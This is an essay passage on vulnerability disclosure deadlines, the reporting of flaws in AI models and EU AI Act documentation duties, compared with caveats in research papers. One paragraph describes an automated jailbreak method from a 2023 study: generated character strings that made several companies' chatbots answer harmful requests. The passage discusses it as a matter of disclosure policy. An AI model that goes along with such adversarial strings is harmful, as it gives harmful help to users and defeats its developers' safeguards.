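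The deadline matters because a software company doesn't bear the full cost of its own flaws. Suppose a flaw costs customers $10,000 a day in break-ins and the company $2,000 a day in lost business. If speeding up the patch costs the company $3,000 for every day saved, it won't hurry, although hurrying would save money overall. Now suppose that publishing the flaw would attract attackers and triple the losses. The company would then lose $6,000 a day, so it has good reason to finish before the deadline. But if it misses the deadline, its customers' losses triple too. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* analyses this choice mathematically, with a public body that sets the period of secrecy and a company that decides when to release the patch. The length of that period affects the quality of the patch as well as its speed.

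### Whether publication speeds up repairs

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested the theory on flaws recorded by CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made companies 137% more likely to release a patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. For example, a hypothetical company with a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any given day would have a 4.7% chance after disclosure, and half of such flaws would have a patch within about 14 days instead of 34.

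Companies also patched severe flaws faster, and they responded faster when CERT/CC was involved. Arora and colleagues suggest this was because CERT/CC had better contacts and companies valued its analysis. If so, a respected intermediary can make a warning more effective even without the power to punish anyone.

Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted how long flaws in the data remained unpatched, and the curves contradicted the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. This finding and the main result can both be right. If finders keep the most dangerous flaws private and companies fix those first, private flaws will seem to get fixed faster until a statistical model adjusts for severity. But the conclusion then depends on how well the model captures the differences between flaws, and this data is more than 20 years old.

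More recent figures are encouraging but lack a comparison group. Project Zero said in 2022 that companies had taken an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported to them in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. These companies all knew that the 90-day limit applied. They had also spent those years hiring security staff and automating updates, so the deadline can't account for the whole drop.

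A deadline also depends on somebody having time to do the work. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports, and publishing on schedule would not have given them more time.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

AI researchers have adopted this practice for some dangerous findings, as the Microsoft team did when it told DNA suppliers about redesigned proteins before publishing. This worked well because a few identifiable companies ran the screening and could install a fix.

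Many AI flaws have no such fix. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon, built a program that generated strings of characters which made several companies' chatbots answer harmful requests. They told the companies before publishing. The companies could easily block the published strings, but the program could produce more, and nobody knew how to remove the underlying weakness. A deadline speeds up a known repair, but it is much less useful when the repair is an unsolved research problem.

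AI also lacks some of the reporting systems and legal protections that security researchers take for granted. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a different group of colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models, company programmes that accept reports on more than security, and legal protection for people who test models in good faith. It also proposed a central body to pass each report to every developer it might concern, since a trick that works on one model often works on others. That would especially help with openly released models. Someone who finds a new fault in Whisper can tell OpenAI, but OpenAI has no list of the products that contain a downloaded copy.

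### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes some technical documents a legal requirement. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to supply clear instructions for use. These must include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger people's health, safety or rights and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions. An employer that ranks candidates by video therefore breaks the law if the instructions exclude video interviews, while someone who deploys CLIP only goes against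 OpenAI's advice.

Article 53 applies at an earlier stage, to providers of general-purpose models such as the large language models behind chatbots. They must give documentation to builders who intend to put the model into their own systems, and it must give those builders a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, size, licence and the kind of data that went into it. Because the annex has no separate entry for known failures, only the general requirement about limitations keeps a provider from completing every item and still producing something closer to a technical specification than a warning.

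The EU amended the timetable in 2026, and the amendments came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* sets out the new dates. As of December 2026, only the first of these duties applies:

| Duty | Applies from | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model providers document their models for builders | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
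| Providers write instructions for stand-alone high-risk systems, and deployers follow them | 2 December 2027 | Mostly national authorities |
| The same, for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Mostly national authorities |

Even the first row has an exception, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments also expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company that breaches any of these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms that break the high-risk rules.

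The delay was partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. For general-purpose models, the Commission points instead to a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it promise to answer builders' requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. This is a much stronger commitment than most builders get from a paper's author. But following the code doesn't give a company the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a formal standard.

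### What the exemptions leave out

Most of the caveats discussed so far would fall outside these rules. The Act doesn't apply to models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also doesn't apply to research done before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university group that publishes a paper therefore has no duty under the Act to describe the hazards of its research.

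A provider that publishes a general-purpose model's files under a free and open-source licence also doesn't owe builders the documentation in Annex XII, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The reasoning is that anyone can inspect an open model, but a builder can't tell from billions of numbers that a model does badly on older people's voices. Narrow models are exempt too. In guidelines from 2025, the Commission gives a model trained only to transcribe speech as an example of one that isn't general-purpose, so Whisper probably wouldn't count as general-purpose.

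The Act could still make caveats more useful by putting pressure on builders. Suppose a university releases a model that ranks CVs and mentions in the paper that it tested only CVs in English. A company adapts the model and sells it to employers across Europe. The company is a provider under the Act because it sells its own product. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that deployers also take on a provider's obligations if they rebrand a high-risk system, modify it substantially or use an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. From December 2027, the company will have to tell employers where the software fails. It could learn this from its own tests, but the caveat in the paper would save it some work. The company would therefore have a strong reason to look for the caveat, even though the university had no duty to write it.

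One rule could have the opposite effect. When a builder turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to cooperate and share information, unless it clearly specified that nobody should use the system that way. Cautious lawyers might therefore advise providers to rule out all high-risk uses in one sentence. A builder who went ahead anyway would then learn less about the system's faults, so the notice would protect the provider more than anyone else.

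### What a paper's caveat lacks

The three kinds of warning differ from each other almost as much as they differ from a caveat.

| Warning | Recipient | Instruction | Deadline | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed drug warning | Doctors who prescribe the drug | Sometimes a specific action, sometimes only care | None, but it applies to every prescription | A possible malpractice claim |
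| Coordinated disclosure | The maker of the flawed program | Fix this flaw | Set by the finder, often 90 days | Publication, bad press and possible attacks |
| AI Act instructions for high-risk systems | Deployers | Use the system as the provider describes | From December 2027 or August 2028 | A fine |
| AI Act documents for general-purpose models | Builders who integrate the model | Often none | Already in force for newer models | No direct penalty for the builder |
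| Caveat in a paper | Whoever happens to read it | Often vague | None | Usually nothing |

A caveat in a research paper usually lacks all four features. An author can add a specific instruction without help, and the British drug warnings suggest that this is worth doing. But an author can impose a penalty only through a licence that somebody is prepared to enforce.

Article 53, in the fourth row, puts less pressure on builders than it appears to because the fine falls on the company that fails to supply the document. A builder who receives the document and never opens it has broken no rule, unless the product is high-risk and some other duty applies. Similarly, the 2020 NeurIPS requirement ensured that authors wrote something but left readers free to ignore it. No study seems to have tested whether the new documents change what builders do.

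### Where the comparison breaks down

The FDA usually warns doctors about a drug after many thousands of people have taken it. An author who publishes a new method often has to guess how people will use it, and may guess wrong. Even a regulator with trial data and patient reports can discourage people from using something that would have helped them, as happened with varenicline. Giving every author's prediction the force of a boxed warning would stop some bad products, but also many good ones.

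Doctors are also easy to find. They hold licences and have employers and insurers, and a regulator can write to all of them. Anyone with a laptop can be a builder, and most countries have no register of builders or body that can discipline them. The AI Act deals with this by regulating products and the companies that sell them, which makes sense but leaves out hobbyists and internal prototypes.

Coordinated disclosure depends on secrecy. The finder of a flaw has influence over the maker while the public doesn't know about it, and loses most of that influence on publication day. Researchers normally publish a method and its caveat together, so they have no secret to use as leverage. They could contact likely builders before publication, as the protein researchers did, but only if they know who those builders are, and anyone might use a new way of training networks.

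A software company and its customers both want flaws fixed, even if they disagree about how quickly. But some AI papers warn about dangerous uses that are exactly what the builder wants. A company that sells surveillance software won't treat a warning about surveillance as a report of a flaw. Wording the warning better or addressing it to a named person wouldn't change what the company does. Only a law against the product or a customer's refusal to buy it would.
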